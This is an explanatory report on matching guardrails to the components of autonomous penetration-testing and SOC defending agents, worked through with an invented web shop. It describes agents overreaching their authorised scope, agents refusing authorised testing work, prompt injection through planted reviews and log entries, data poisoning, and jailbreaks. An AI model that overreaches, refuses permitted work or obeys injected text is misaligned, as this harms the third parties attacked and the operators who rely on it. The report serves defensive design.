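# Matching guardrails to the components of autonomous security agents

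## What an autonomous security agent consists of and how it can be misused

An autonomous security agent is an AI system that plans and carries out security work through tools, with little or no human approval of individual steps. A large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, chooses each step, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the output to the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the wider class of agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on behalf of a human user.

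Security agents come in two main kinds. Testing agents attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does (penetration testing). Defending agents investigate alerts for the organisation under attack and, where the organisation allows it, act on them. A testing agent can break into machines and a defending agent can disconnect them, so either can do serious damage if it acts on the wrong machines. Designers therefore add guardrails, which are mechanisms inside the model or outside it that prevent, block, limit or escalate an unwanted action.

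Both kinds already work on live networks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested an agent named ARTEMIS alongside ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and outscored nine of the ten professionals. For defence, Microsoft says its Defender product automatically isolates machines, disables compromised accounts and blocks malicious addresses. Microsoft (2026) has also announced an agent that judges whether phishing, identity and cloud alerts are real threats. These are a vendor's accounts of its own products, but they show which powers customers can now give to automated systems. The language model need not be the component that acts. In Microsoft's example of a stolen password, built-in defences lock the account and isolate the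 device within seconds, while an AI agent starts an investigation.

### An invented shop and its two agents

The running example is invented. A company sells goods at shop.example.com and hires a testing agent for five days to examine the site. The company and the testing firm agree a scope, meaning the targets, accounts and operations that the owner has authorised:

- Targets: shop.example.com and the sixteen addresses of 203.0.113.0/28, whose last number runs from 0 to 15.
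- Accounts: two test accounts that the shop has set up for the purpose.
- Off limits: the admin panel, other customers' orders and the outside payment provider.

The shop also has its own defending agent. It reads the shop's logs and can disable an account or isolate a laptop from the network without human help.

In one example cycle, the testing agent checks whether one customer can read another customer's order. The model receives its context, a block of text containing the task, the scope and the result of the previous step, which here is an order page belonging to the first test account. The second test account should not be able to see that order, so the model plans to try opening it from that account. It then writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness is the software that supplies the context, runs the tool calls and returns the results. It sends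 the request to the shop and returns the reply to the model as text. If the order appears, the agent has found a weakness without accessing a real customer's data, and it stores a note of the page, the account and the outcome. The next cycle starts from that note.

Throughout, the model produced only text and the harness acted on it, so a guardrail can operate between the two.

The defending agent follows the same cycle. Given an alert about an employee's account logging in from an unfamiliar country, for example, the model plans what evidence it needs, calls a log search, reads the records, notes its findings, and either searches again or decides. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this cycle. Each agent received one alert and a fixed search interface to a SIEM (security information and event management system,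 the searchable store of an organisation's logs and alerts), and had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to a human analyst. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a real attack sequence in the recorded data. Agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each of the five common ways of organising the model's reasoning.

Much of the trouble came from how the agents interpreted search results. When the searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that that particular search found nothing. The figures come from a single four-day scenario, and two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the figures mostly measure how the agents treat someone probing a website. Still, wrongly dismissing an alert is a serious error because the alert may get no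 further review.

### The components

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe a slightly longer loop (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) and list ten components for agents in general. Seven are enough for matching guardrails to a security agent. The important facts about each component are what reaches it and what it can then do.

| Component | What it receives | What it can do | What changes in a team of agents |
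|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The context, as text | Produce text: a plan, a note, a tool call | Several models, or copies of one, run side by side |
| Context | Task, scope, tool descriptions, results, notes | Determine what the model has to go on at this step | Each agent has its own, and other agents' messages enter it |
| Planner | The goal and the findings so far | Split the goal into steps and pick the next | Often a separate agent that hands out tasks |
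| Memory | Notes and summaries from earlier steps or runs | Bring old material back into the context | Several agents may write to one store |
| Tools | A tool call with its arguments | Scan a host, request a page, search logs, disable an account | Different agents can hold different tools |
| Execution environment | Commands and programs | Run them with whatever files, network access and passwords it holds | Agents may share a machine or have one each |
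| Links to other agents | Messages, tasks, results | Set another agent's task or sway its conclusion | Exist only in a team |

The harness is not in the table because it connects all seven components listed there, but it affects performance more than that role suggests. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several harnesses on the same network. It scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a research harness called CyAgent. A buyer therefore learns rather little about an agent from an assessment of the bare model.

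In a single agent, the planner and the model are often the same LLM, which observes, chooses actions and interprets results. T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, surveyed nine single-agent designs for penetration testing and rated three as having partial persistent memory and none as having full persistent memory. Multi-agent systems have more components. ARTEMIS, for example, has a supervisor that manages the work, sub-agents, a module that writes the sub-agents' instructions for each task, and a triage module that checks whether a reported weakness is relevant and reproducible. At its peak, it ran eight sub-agents at once. Each hand-over between these components is another point at which a wrong or planted statement can spread.

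A team of agents can also be safer than a single agent, if the agents are really separate. Tsegai and colleagues found that a model reviewing its own work in the same context did more harm than good. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but spoiled 132. Their alternative, AIDA, splits the job among four agents. A Strategist asks for evidence and proposes a decision, an Executor runs the searches, an Adversary challenges the proposal from a separate context, and a Judge rules on the dispute. All four work from a shared record that they can add to but not delete from. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that really were attacks. However, the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on those same alerts, so it will probably do worse on new ones. The shared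 record also creates a risk that their experiment did not set out to measure. If an attacker plants misleading text in a log, all four agents may read it.

T Y and Nath locate such dangers at three trust boundaries, the points where material passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The model boundary lies between the LLM and the agent framework around it, and poisoned training data crosses it long before a customer uses the agent. The context boundary separates the designer's instructions from material that arrives during the run, such as web pages, logs, retrieved documents and old notes. The execution boundary is where text becomes action. In the shop example, a product page crosses the context boundary, and the next tool call crosses the execution boundary.

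### Three sources of harm

Suppose the shop's payment provider, which the agent is not authorised to test, finds attack traffic from the agent in its logs. That traffic could have at least three causes.

In the first story, an outsider has posted a product review on the shop's site containing instructions for any AI system that reads the page. The agent reads the review while working and follows the instruction to turn its tools on the provider. The outsider has hijacked the agent through indirect prompt injection, a technique that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user.

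Alternatively, an employee of the testing firm may have added the provider's address to the target list without asking the provider. This is operator misuse, because the agent is doing exactly what it was told and the outsider's planted review is not involved.

The remaining possibility is overreach, in which the agent exceeds its authority unprompted and without ill will. While testing the checkout, the agent reaches the provider's payment page and keeps testing there because the page looks like the next step of the task.

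The tool call can be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A filter that detects hidden instructions might stop the hijacking but not the overreach, which involves no hidden instructions. Checking each call against the written scope stops both, but it doesn't stop the employee, who wrote the scope. Preventing operator misuse requires controlling who may use the agent and who may edit its target list.

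The US standards institute NIST draws part of this distinction in its request for information on agent security. It separates risks from adversarial data, risks from insecure models (for instance, models with poisoned training data), and risks that a model takes harmful actions even without adversarial inputs. The first corresponds to hijacking and the last to overreach. On operator misuse, Lin and colleagues cite reports from AI developers that threat actors, from nation-states to financially motivated groups, have begun to use AI in their operations.

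Defending agents are open to the same harms. Logs record what visitors send, so an intruder writes part of the evidence the agent reads. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that manipulation in these records can subvert LLM-driven operations from end to end, and that a single recommended "block IP" or "kill process" may run on every machine in the organisation. In the shop, a planted log entry could lead the agent to disable the account of the administrator who would have noticed the intrusion. Overreach can look more mundane, such as a plan that restores a machine before anyone has examined it and so destroys the evidence. *SOCpilot* (2026) gives this example in its study of assistants that propose response plans without executing them. Such a plan can look sensible to a hurried reviewer, and an agent that executes its own plans may have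 no reviewer at all. Such agents can also have drastic actions available. The automatic detectors of *BlueSTAR* (2026), a defending system that combines written rules with an LLM, can end a session, isolate a host or delete a user.

### Why chatbot guardrails do not transfer

Most existing LLM guardrails were designed for chatbots. T Y and Nath argue that they rest on four assumptions: a human supervises, exchanges are short, the input comes from trusted channels, and the output is only text. They base this argument on published designs and attack papers rather than on attacking the agents themselves, but each assumption is easy to check against the shop.

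A chatbot's user reads the answer before acting on it, but the testing agent may make hundreds of calls overnight with nobody reading them. A person can supervise the agent, as in Lin and colleagues' study, where a researcher watched the runs at all times and could stop them while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went out of scope. But much of the appeal of some ARTEMIS configurations is their price, $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional tester, and paying someone a tester's wage to watch full-time would more than cancel the saving.

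Long runs create a different problem because an agent can reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look innocent, whereas a chatbot filter judges one message and one reply. Qi and colleagues note that a minor error early in a run can also cascade into high-impact actions. Instructions can also be lost from the context during a long run. ARTEMIS works for many hours by summarising its progress, clearing the context and resuming from the summary. If a summary omits the line about the payment provider, the model will no longer see that line unless the harness puts it back.

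The assumption that input can be trusted fails most clearly. The testing agent spends its five days reading pages from a system that it is attacking and that other attackers may already control. T Y and Nath consider manipulation of this run-time material the most realistic threat to a deployed testing agent, since the target itself is an untrusted source. Designers cannot cut off this source, because the agent must read it to test the system.

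An agent can take actions as well as produce text. Qi and colleagues point out that an injection that may make a chatbot produce a misleading paragraph can lead an agent with tools to unauthorised code execution, data theft or irreversible actions. A content filter that looks for offensive or dangerous prose is unlikely to catch a tool call that disables an account.

In security work, authorised and unauthorised commands can also differ very little in meaning, which T Y and Nath call policy proximity. Suppose the testing agent scans 203.0.113.5 for open services, as the shop has agreed. The same command against 203.0.113.20, five addresses past the end of the authorised block, reaches somebody else's machine, and in many countries an attack on that machine would be a crime. Filters that judge meaning are poorly suited to detecting a difference of two digits. If they block all scanning, they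 produce false denials, which are legitimate actions stopped by a guardrail, and the agent can't do its job.

Permission for a security test comes from an agreement separate from the command. For the university network, this was a vulnerability disclosure policy that promised testers safe harbour and prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions. A model given only a request cannot verify such an agreement, so its refusals are a poor substitute for checking whether an action is in scope. Lin and colleagues found that two of the existing agents they tried, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the authorised task, while ARTEMIS met no refusals using the same underlying models. They attribute the difference to the harness and the prompts.

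An agent can also do harm at an address it is allowed to test. Lin and colleagues point out that large network scans can degrade critical services much as a denial-of-service attack would, and that some tests can alter or delete data. The shop's scope would be safer if it limited how aggressively the agent may test as well as which systems it may target.

### Four principles from 1975

The problem of confining a program that may misbehave is much older than LLMs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and four of them are the most important for agents.

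Least privilege means that every program and every user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when misuse is suspected. The testing agent should therefore have two test accounts and no administrator password, even if a password would speed up its work. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to data, proposing a design that creates a short-lived agent for each task, gives it only the information the task needs, and discards it afterwards.

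Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. The agent's five-hundredth tool call needs the same check as its first, and the agent must have no network route that bypasses it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change after that check. For example, if the shop withdraws a test account on day three, an approval saved on day one is no longer valid.

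Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies all access except what it lists as permitted. If the agent discovers a server that isn't on the list, it can't access that server until the owner adds it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed.

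Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock an action. For example, the defending agent could propose disabling an administrator's account, and a human would have to approve it. A second opinion from the same model in the same context barely counts as a second key, given how badly self-review performed in the alert-triage experiment.

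A notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that organisations have begun to apply least privilege to their agents. Christodorescu and colleagues identify several difficulties in applying classic security principles to agents, starting with the component that enforces them. If an LLM does the enforcing, the guarantee is only statistical. An attacker can look for the 1% of cases missed by a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. They recommend basing decisions on deterministic information from outside the model.

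The policy also has to change with each request. An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance, but an agent's needs depend on what the user asks for in plain language. Setting the policy is easier for the testing agent than for a general office assistant, because a professional engagement normally starts with a written scope that software can check. It is harder for the defending agent, because which account it should be able to disable depends on an attack that has not happened yet.

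Designers also have to decide where to check an agent's actions. Rules about individual keystrokes are brittle, and rules about intentions are hard to enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues cite a design for browser agents that checks the web requests themselves, where an action has a recognisable meaning whatever clicks produced it. The hardest problem may be what they call dynamic instruction following. An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, since it learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation. A rule that it should ignore all instructions in outside material would prevent hijacking, but it would also prevent a good deal of useful work.

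Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble, and advised designers to review the part of the design that violates a principle until the trouble is accounted for or turns out not to matter.

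## Choosing a guardrail for each component

Reviewing a design against these principles means going through the agent part by part. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the components, with what each one receives and what it can do.
2. Mark the trust boundaries between them.
3. Name what can go wrong at each boundary through hijacking, operator misuse or overreach.
4. Choose a guardrail for each of those failures.
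5. Record what the guardrail leaves uncovered.

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose a similar procedure that produces an Agent Risk Register. The register lists each of the agent's capabilities with a risk and a concrete scenario. In their hospital example, access to patient records carries the risk that the agent leaks a patient's identity while summarising a case. They then attach written rules to the entries, such as read-only access to records, and send high-impact actions, such as a change of treatment, to a clinician. They also use the entries to derive the tests to run before deployment. Their sample register has no column for what remains uncovered, but one is worth adding because it shows where a second guardrail is needed.

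For the boundaries, lecture slides from UT Austin suggest pairing each untrusted source with each "dangerous sink", a tool or service through which text can change or disclose something. The testing agent's untrusted sources include product reviews and error messages, and its sinks include the tool that sends web requests and the store that holds its notes. Pairing a planted review with the request tool reveals the attack on the payment provider, and pairing it with the notes reveals that the agent could save a false statement and read it again two days later. Pairing takes longer than listing components, but it finds failures that start in one component and end in another.

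A list of components can also miss the harness. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) studies an open-source assistant that browses, edits files and runs tools. It traces the assistant's risks through eight stages, including authenticating requests, delivering results and storing logs. All three matter to the shop. A stranger who can start a run without logging in does not need to plant a review. The final test report lists every weakness the shop has not yet repaired, so emailing it to the wrong address would be a serious leak.

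### Four kinds of guardrail

The main choice in step four is whether a fixed rule, a judge model, or a person should make the decision, or whether the environment should make the action impossible so that no decision is needed.

A fixed rule is best wherever someone can write down the answer before the run begins. For example, 203.0.113.20 is either in scope or out of scope for all five days. Ordinary software can check this every time, and text on a web page can't change the result.

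Whether an action is within scope sometimes depends on what the agent has already established. Requesting one order page is a normal test, but requesting four hundred in a row may be the start of copying a customer database. A judge model, a second LLM that classifies actions as within or outside scope, can take this context into account, but it can also be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. The judge should therefore be able to block actions that the rules allow, but not to override the rules when they block an action.

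A person should decide whether to allow any action whose harm cannot be undone, such as a test that would delete live orders. Code should hold the list of triggers for that review. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against letting the model decide when it needs human review, since a hostile prompt or an ambiguous instruction could then bypass the review. Human review is also slow, and people stop reading the requests if they come too often. Li and colleagues treat catching dangerous actions without overwhelming operators as an open research question.

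Containment is for cases where the rule has a gap, the judge is wrong and the person clicks "approve" without looking. If the testing agent's network has no route to the payment provider, an attack on the provider fails even if the other guardrails allowed it. Every agent needs containment, and the other three kinds of guardrail can be combined with it. When the defending agent tries to isolate a laptop, for example, a rule can list the laptops it may isolate, a judge can weigh the evidence, and a person can decide about the one machine that runs the warehouse.

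Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give similar advice. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they regard fail-safe defaults for tool calls as the most critical pattern for securing agents. They would send high-impact actions to a human regardless of the agent's confidence, and let low-impact, high-confidence actions run unattended.

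They also recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect anomalies. That is practical for the defending agent, which runs at the shop all year, but the testing agent runs for only five days, so the shop can't rely on learned patterns to catch it misbehaving.

The choice of guardrail also depends on who controls each layer. Microsoft divides an agent's defences into four layers: the model, the safety system around it (content filters and logging), the application, and how the product is presented to users. The application layer holds the permissions, workflows and escalation paths, and Microsoft calls it the only layer that builders fully control. The shop can't retrain the model its agents use, but it can decide which addresses and accounts the agents can reach.

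### The procedure applied to the shop

The table below applies the five steps to the two invented agents. The model is at the model boundary. The context, planner and memory handle material that crosses the context boundary, and the remaining components are at the execution boundary.

| Component | Agent | What can go wrong | Guardrail | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Both | Poisoned training data has left a hidden behaviour | Supplier checks before purchase; containment afterwards | A behaviour that no check triggers |
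| Context | Testing | A planted review tells the agent to attack the payment provider | Filter for hidden instructions; harness repeats the scope at each step | False facts that contain no instruction |
| Context | Defending | A planted log entry blames an administrator | Harness marks text that visitors wrote; rule requires a second source of evidence | An intruder who can write to both sources |
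| Planner | Testing | The agent treats the provider's payment page as the next step of the checkout | Rule rejects plans that name a target outside the scope | A harmful plan against an authorised target |
| Planner | Defending | The plan restores a laptop before anyone has copied the evidence | Rule puts copying before restoring | Evidence that nobody thought to list |
| Memory | Testing | A false note puts the admin panel in scope | Scope stays in a file that the agent cannot change | False notes about technical findings |
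| Memory | Defending | An old note calls an intruder's address harmless | Notes carry their source and an expiry date | A recent mistake from a trusted source |
| Tools | Testing | A scan runs against 203.0.113.20 | Rule checks the address of every call | Damage to an authorised address |
| Tools | Defending | The agent disables an administrator's account | Person approves for listed accounts | A careless approval; a real attack that continues during the wait |
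| Execution environment | Testing | A downloaded program opens its own connection | Network reaches only the sixteen authorised addresses | Data that leaves through the shop itself |
| Execution environment | Defending | Somebody steals the agent's credentials | Separate identity with short-lived credentials | Misuse before they expire |
| Links to other agents | Either, if split into several | One agent passes on a planted instruction | Messages have a fixed format and a maximum length | A short lie in the right format |

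The last column often shows which guardrail to add next. For example, damage to an authorised address calls for a limit on how fast the agent may send requests, which is another fixed rule and takes little work to add.

Checking the agent's requests is not enough, because a permitted request can return forbidden data. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore want the trusted part of the system to check responses against the policy as well. This problem is common in penetration tests. Suppose the agent requests the order numbered one after its own test order. The web address and the account are both in scope, but if the shop has the weakness that the agent is testing for, the reply will contain a real customer's name and address. The harness can compare each order number in the reply with the list of test orders, hide any order that isn't on the list, and report to the model only that such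 an order appeared, which reveals the weakness without exposing the customer's data to the model.

Qi and colleagues arrange controls by stage instead of by component, which makes their list a useful cross-check. Their system validates input during perception, verifies plans against the constraints, restricts actions as they run, looks for anomalies during reflection, and logs throughout. Compared with this list, the shop table lacks a control at the reflection stage, so nothing checks the testing agent's conclusion about whether a weakness exists.

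### A ready-made classification of attacks

Designers of testing agents can base the third step on the work of T Y and Nath, who sort attacks on such agents into six categories and define a matching category of guardrail for each, G-A to G-F. Attack categories A to C arise from the language model itself, while D to F arise only when a system adds memory, several agents or tools.

| Category | What the attacker does | Matching guardrails | Code for the shortfall |
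|---|---|---|---|
| A: pre-training | Poisons the text on which the model first trains | Check where data came from; search for hidden triggers | FM |
| B: fine-tuning and alignment | Corrupts later training data or add-on weights | Audit add-ons; make safety training resist tampering | FM |
| C: inference-time | Feeds the running model hostile text | Filter inputs and outputs | OFN, sometimes ENV |
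| D: memory and knowledge | Plants false entries in notes or reference documents | Check documents and memory updates | UNT |
| E: multi-agent coordination | Uses one agent to mislead the others | Authenticate messages; compare the agents' observations | ROL |
| F: tool and execution | Tampers with tools, or chains harmless-looking calls | Check calls, and sequences of calls, before they run | SEM |

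T Y and Nath also sort the attackers by what they can reach. Categories A and B require access to the model's development. For C and D, the attacker only needs to influence what the agent reads, and for E and F, the attacker interferes with the agents' messages, tools or workflow.

The codes in the last column give the main reason existing guardrails fall short in the twenty testing systems that T Y and Nath examined. FM means that the system inherits its protection from a proprietary foundation model, so its designers can neither verify nor adapt that protection. OFN means that the model is trained to refuse attacks, which conflicts with penetration testing. ENV means that hostile observations build up during a run and bias later reasoning. UNT means that nobody checks where memory or documents came from. ROL means that cooperating agents do not verify each other's roles, so a compromised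 agent can influence the rest. SEM means that commands are ambiguous until they run.

The categories make a good checklist, but the verdicts on individual systems are much weaker. They also rest on published designs, not on attacks. T Y and Nath define "high" exposure to mean that the design is directly exposed and its publication reports no mitigation. A system can therefore get a worse rating because its developers left a safeguard out of their paper.

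The codes barely distinguish the systems. All eleven multi-agent systems have the same row, which contains five different codes, one of them twice: FM, FM, OFN, UNT, ROL, SEM. The nine single-agent systems have only three different rows, and four of those systems have the code ENV. No multi-agent system has it, although a team of agents also reads whatever its target sends back. T Y and Nath use shading to grade a shortfall as high, moderate or low. Shading can show that two systems with the same code differ in severity, but it gives no further reason for the shortfall, so a designer would not know what to build differently.

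Their separate exposure ratings are more informative. Among the multi-agent systems, CAI rates high in all six categories because it supports many models and outside tools, while Incalmo, whose planning and execution are better isolated, rates no higher than medium. But these ratings also have problems. T Y and Nath write that exposure to categories A and B depends mostly on the underlying model, yet they rate AutoAttacker medium and HackingBuddyGPT low in both categories while listing GPT-4 as the model for both systems. They also say PenHeal has document retrieval and partial memory, but mark memory guardrails as not applicable to it.

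Another inconsistency affects step two of the procedure. T Y and Nath place inference-time attacks at the model boundary in one passage and at the context boundary in another. The context boundary is the better choice because an attack such as a planted review leaves the model's weights unchanged, so defending against it is mainly the job of whoever builds the agent. A designer who placed these attacks at the model boundary might wait for the model's supplier to solve the problem.

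Attacks and guardrails also don't match one to one, as T Y and Nath partly concede. They describe hybrid attacks that span several categories and conclude that a defence at a single layer isn't enough. For example, a guard on the agent's memory would not stop an attack that chains harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence. Even the planted review can span three categories, because it enters as hostile text (C), is saved as a note (D) and causes harm through a tool call (F). A guardrail at any of these points could stop it.

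Li and colleagues offer a more realistic mapping, in which one control can address several risks and one risk can have several controls. Least privilege limits the damage from both injected instructions and honest mistakes, and logs help investigators tell the two apart afterwards. They argue for the mapping on engineering grounds and do not claim to have validated it by experiment. It includes harmful misoperation, their term for damage that requires no attacker. All six of T Y and Nath's categories describe attacks, so a designer who relied on them alone would leave overreach out of the table.

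### Three capabilities to keep apart

A component-by-component table can also miss dangers that come from combining components. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In an injection attack, the untrusted content brings in the attacker's instruction, the private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the external connection carries it out. If any one of the three is missing, this theft fails, even if the model would follow every injected instruction.

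Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or (C) it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and should require a person's approval or another reliable check.

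Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state. The defending agent reads logs that intruders can write to and holds information about employees, but it may have no way to send anything outside the company. If so, it would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's, because it can disable accounts.

Software can enforce the rule when it grants permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a fixed filter that removes web requests from a task's proposed permissions if they also include database reading. This is sensible for an office assistant, but a testing agent needs web requests to test a web shop.

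The rule has gaps even where designers can follow it. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. He is right, because the testing agent could still read the planted review and attack the payment provider even if it held no secrets. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

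### Splitting the testing agent

The testing agent needs all three capabilities. It reads pages from a site that others may control, it holds passwords and a growing list of unrepaired weaknesses, and it must send requests to the shop. Having a person approve each request would satisfy Meta's rule but defeat most of the purpose of an autonomous agent. The alternative is to divide the agent so that no part an attacker can send input to has all three capabilities.

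*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets out one such division. A part with few privileges reads the untrusted material and may propose actions. A part with more privileges carries out authorised actions through a gate, and sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The security comes from the gate, so it does not depend on the model noticing an attack. For the shop, three parts would do:

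| Part | Untrusted content | Sensitive data | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent | Raw pages | Passwords and all findings | Yes |
| Reader, an LLM | Raw pages | Only what the current page shows | None |
| Planner, an LLM | Short notes from the reader | Findings, but no passwords | Can only propose requests |
| Sender, ordinary software | Passes pages on without interpreting them | Test passwords | Authorised addresses only |

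If the reader follows the instructions in the planted review, it can only put something misleading in its note to the planner, because it has no network connection and no list of findings. If the note then leads the planner to propose a request to the payment provider, the sender blocks the request because the provider's address is not on the sender's list, so the attacker gains nothing despite fooling two language models.

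A testing agent also writes small programs, and the division should extend to them. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves. The runtime separates writing a program from running it, and approval applies to the program's exact bytes, so nobody can change it between approval and execution. An agent can grant powers to the agents it creates, but never to itself.

The split does not prevent three kinds of harm. The reader can report that a page is harmless when it isn't, so the shop's report misses the problem. The planner can propose a damaging request to an authorised address. Findings can also leak through the shop itself, which is easier to overlook. For example, if a misleading note leads the planner to post its list of weaknesses as a product review, the sender will let the request through because the address is authorised, and the attacker can then read the list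 in the shop's reviews. A rule that limits what the sender may put into forms would reduce this risk.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how much usefulness an agent loses when it is split in two. The first test used 232 software bugs, with a malicious instruction hidden in each bug report. An undivided agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed the attacker in 97.0% of cases. When the researchers split the agent and allowed no messages from the part that read the reports to the part that changed the code, no attacks succeeded, but no bugs were fixed either, because the second part had no information about what was wrong.

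Hu and colleagues' own design lets a small amount of information through. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters about the next step. The Safe Agent acts on the hint without seeing the original text. A detector also screens the hints for injected instructions. This pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the standard attacks worked. Hu and colleagues reason that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts, while a useful hint can be short. In their tests, longer hints improved the work but also made attacks succeed more often.

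Short hints work well for some of the shop's tests. For example, "Order 1042 belongs to account A but opened from account B" is 57 characters long and contains everything the planner needs. Other weaknesses show up only in the exact wording of an error message or in a detail that nothing prompts the reader to report, and a short hint will leave them out.

Hu and colleagues also tried a harder attack designed with knowledge of their defence. They took complete control of the Explore Agent's hints, but the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in only 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, which suggests that chance played a large part. An attacker who can try repeatedly may therefore still succeed. The split agent cost about twice as much to run as the undivided one.

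The bug-fixing figures probably overstate how well the method would work for penetration testing. The Safe Agent could read the code and the output of its own commands, and only the bug report was untrusted. In the shop, nearly every result comes from the untrusted side. A closer comparison is AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which all tool output is untrusted. With hints of up to 200 characters, the split agent completed 62.9% of those tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undivided agent, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time instead of 41.5%. On tasks in the messaging program Slack, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The attacks were the benchmark's standard ones, not tailored to the defence.

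CaMeL, an older design that fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues allowed it three retries instead of ten to save computing, and its original developers reported about 35%. Either way, it loses nearly half of the work, and it would be poorly suited to penetration testing, where the tester learns what to try next from the target's replies.

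A cheaper option for the shop is to remove most of the sensitive data. The test accounts contain only invented orders, so the valuable secret is the list of findings. The harness could start a fresh session for each test and move every finding into a store that the testing session can't read. After testing, a separate session with no network connection could read the store and write the report for a person to send. Meta describes a similar one-way switch, in which an agent loses its outside connection before it gains access to internal systems. The drawback is that the agent can't combine small weaknesses found in different sessions, and serious attacks often consist of such combinations. Willison's objection still applies to each testing session, so the address rule and the restricted network have to stay.

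The defending agent has no such option, because it can't judge an alert without the logs and the employee records. The capability to restrict is therefore its power to act. The part that reads the logs can choose an action from a fixed menu, such as "disable account 318". Conventional software can then carry out the action on ordinary accounts and ask a person to approve it for administrators. An intruder who plants a convincing log entry could still lock a sales clerk out for an hour, but could not lock out the administrator without also convincing a person.

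## Safeguards in the model and limits on who may use the agent

Safeguards in the model depend largely on the company that developed it. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and decide which customers may use it with fewer restrictions.

### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the tendency to refuse is present wherever the model runs. A classifier is a separate program that scores requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer, and blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. The developer can turn a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else.

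Trained refusals are harder to adjust for each customer, but developers can do it to some extent. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that helps separate the two layers, using requests for advanced attack work such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the classifiers that screen the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Training therefore accounts for nearly all the refusals on these requests, and a tester would gain little from having the classifiers turned off. OpenAI ran the test itself and measured how often the models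 responded, not whether their answers worked.

Attackers can get past both layers with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that government testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That would discourage a casual user, but a state-backed group can easily devote several hours to the task.

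### When testers and attackers ask for the same thing

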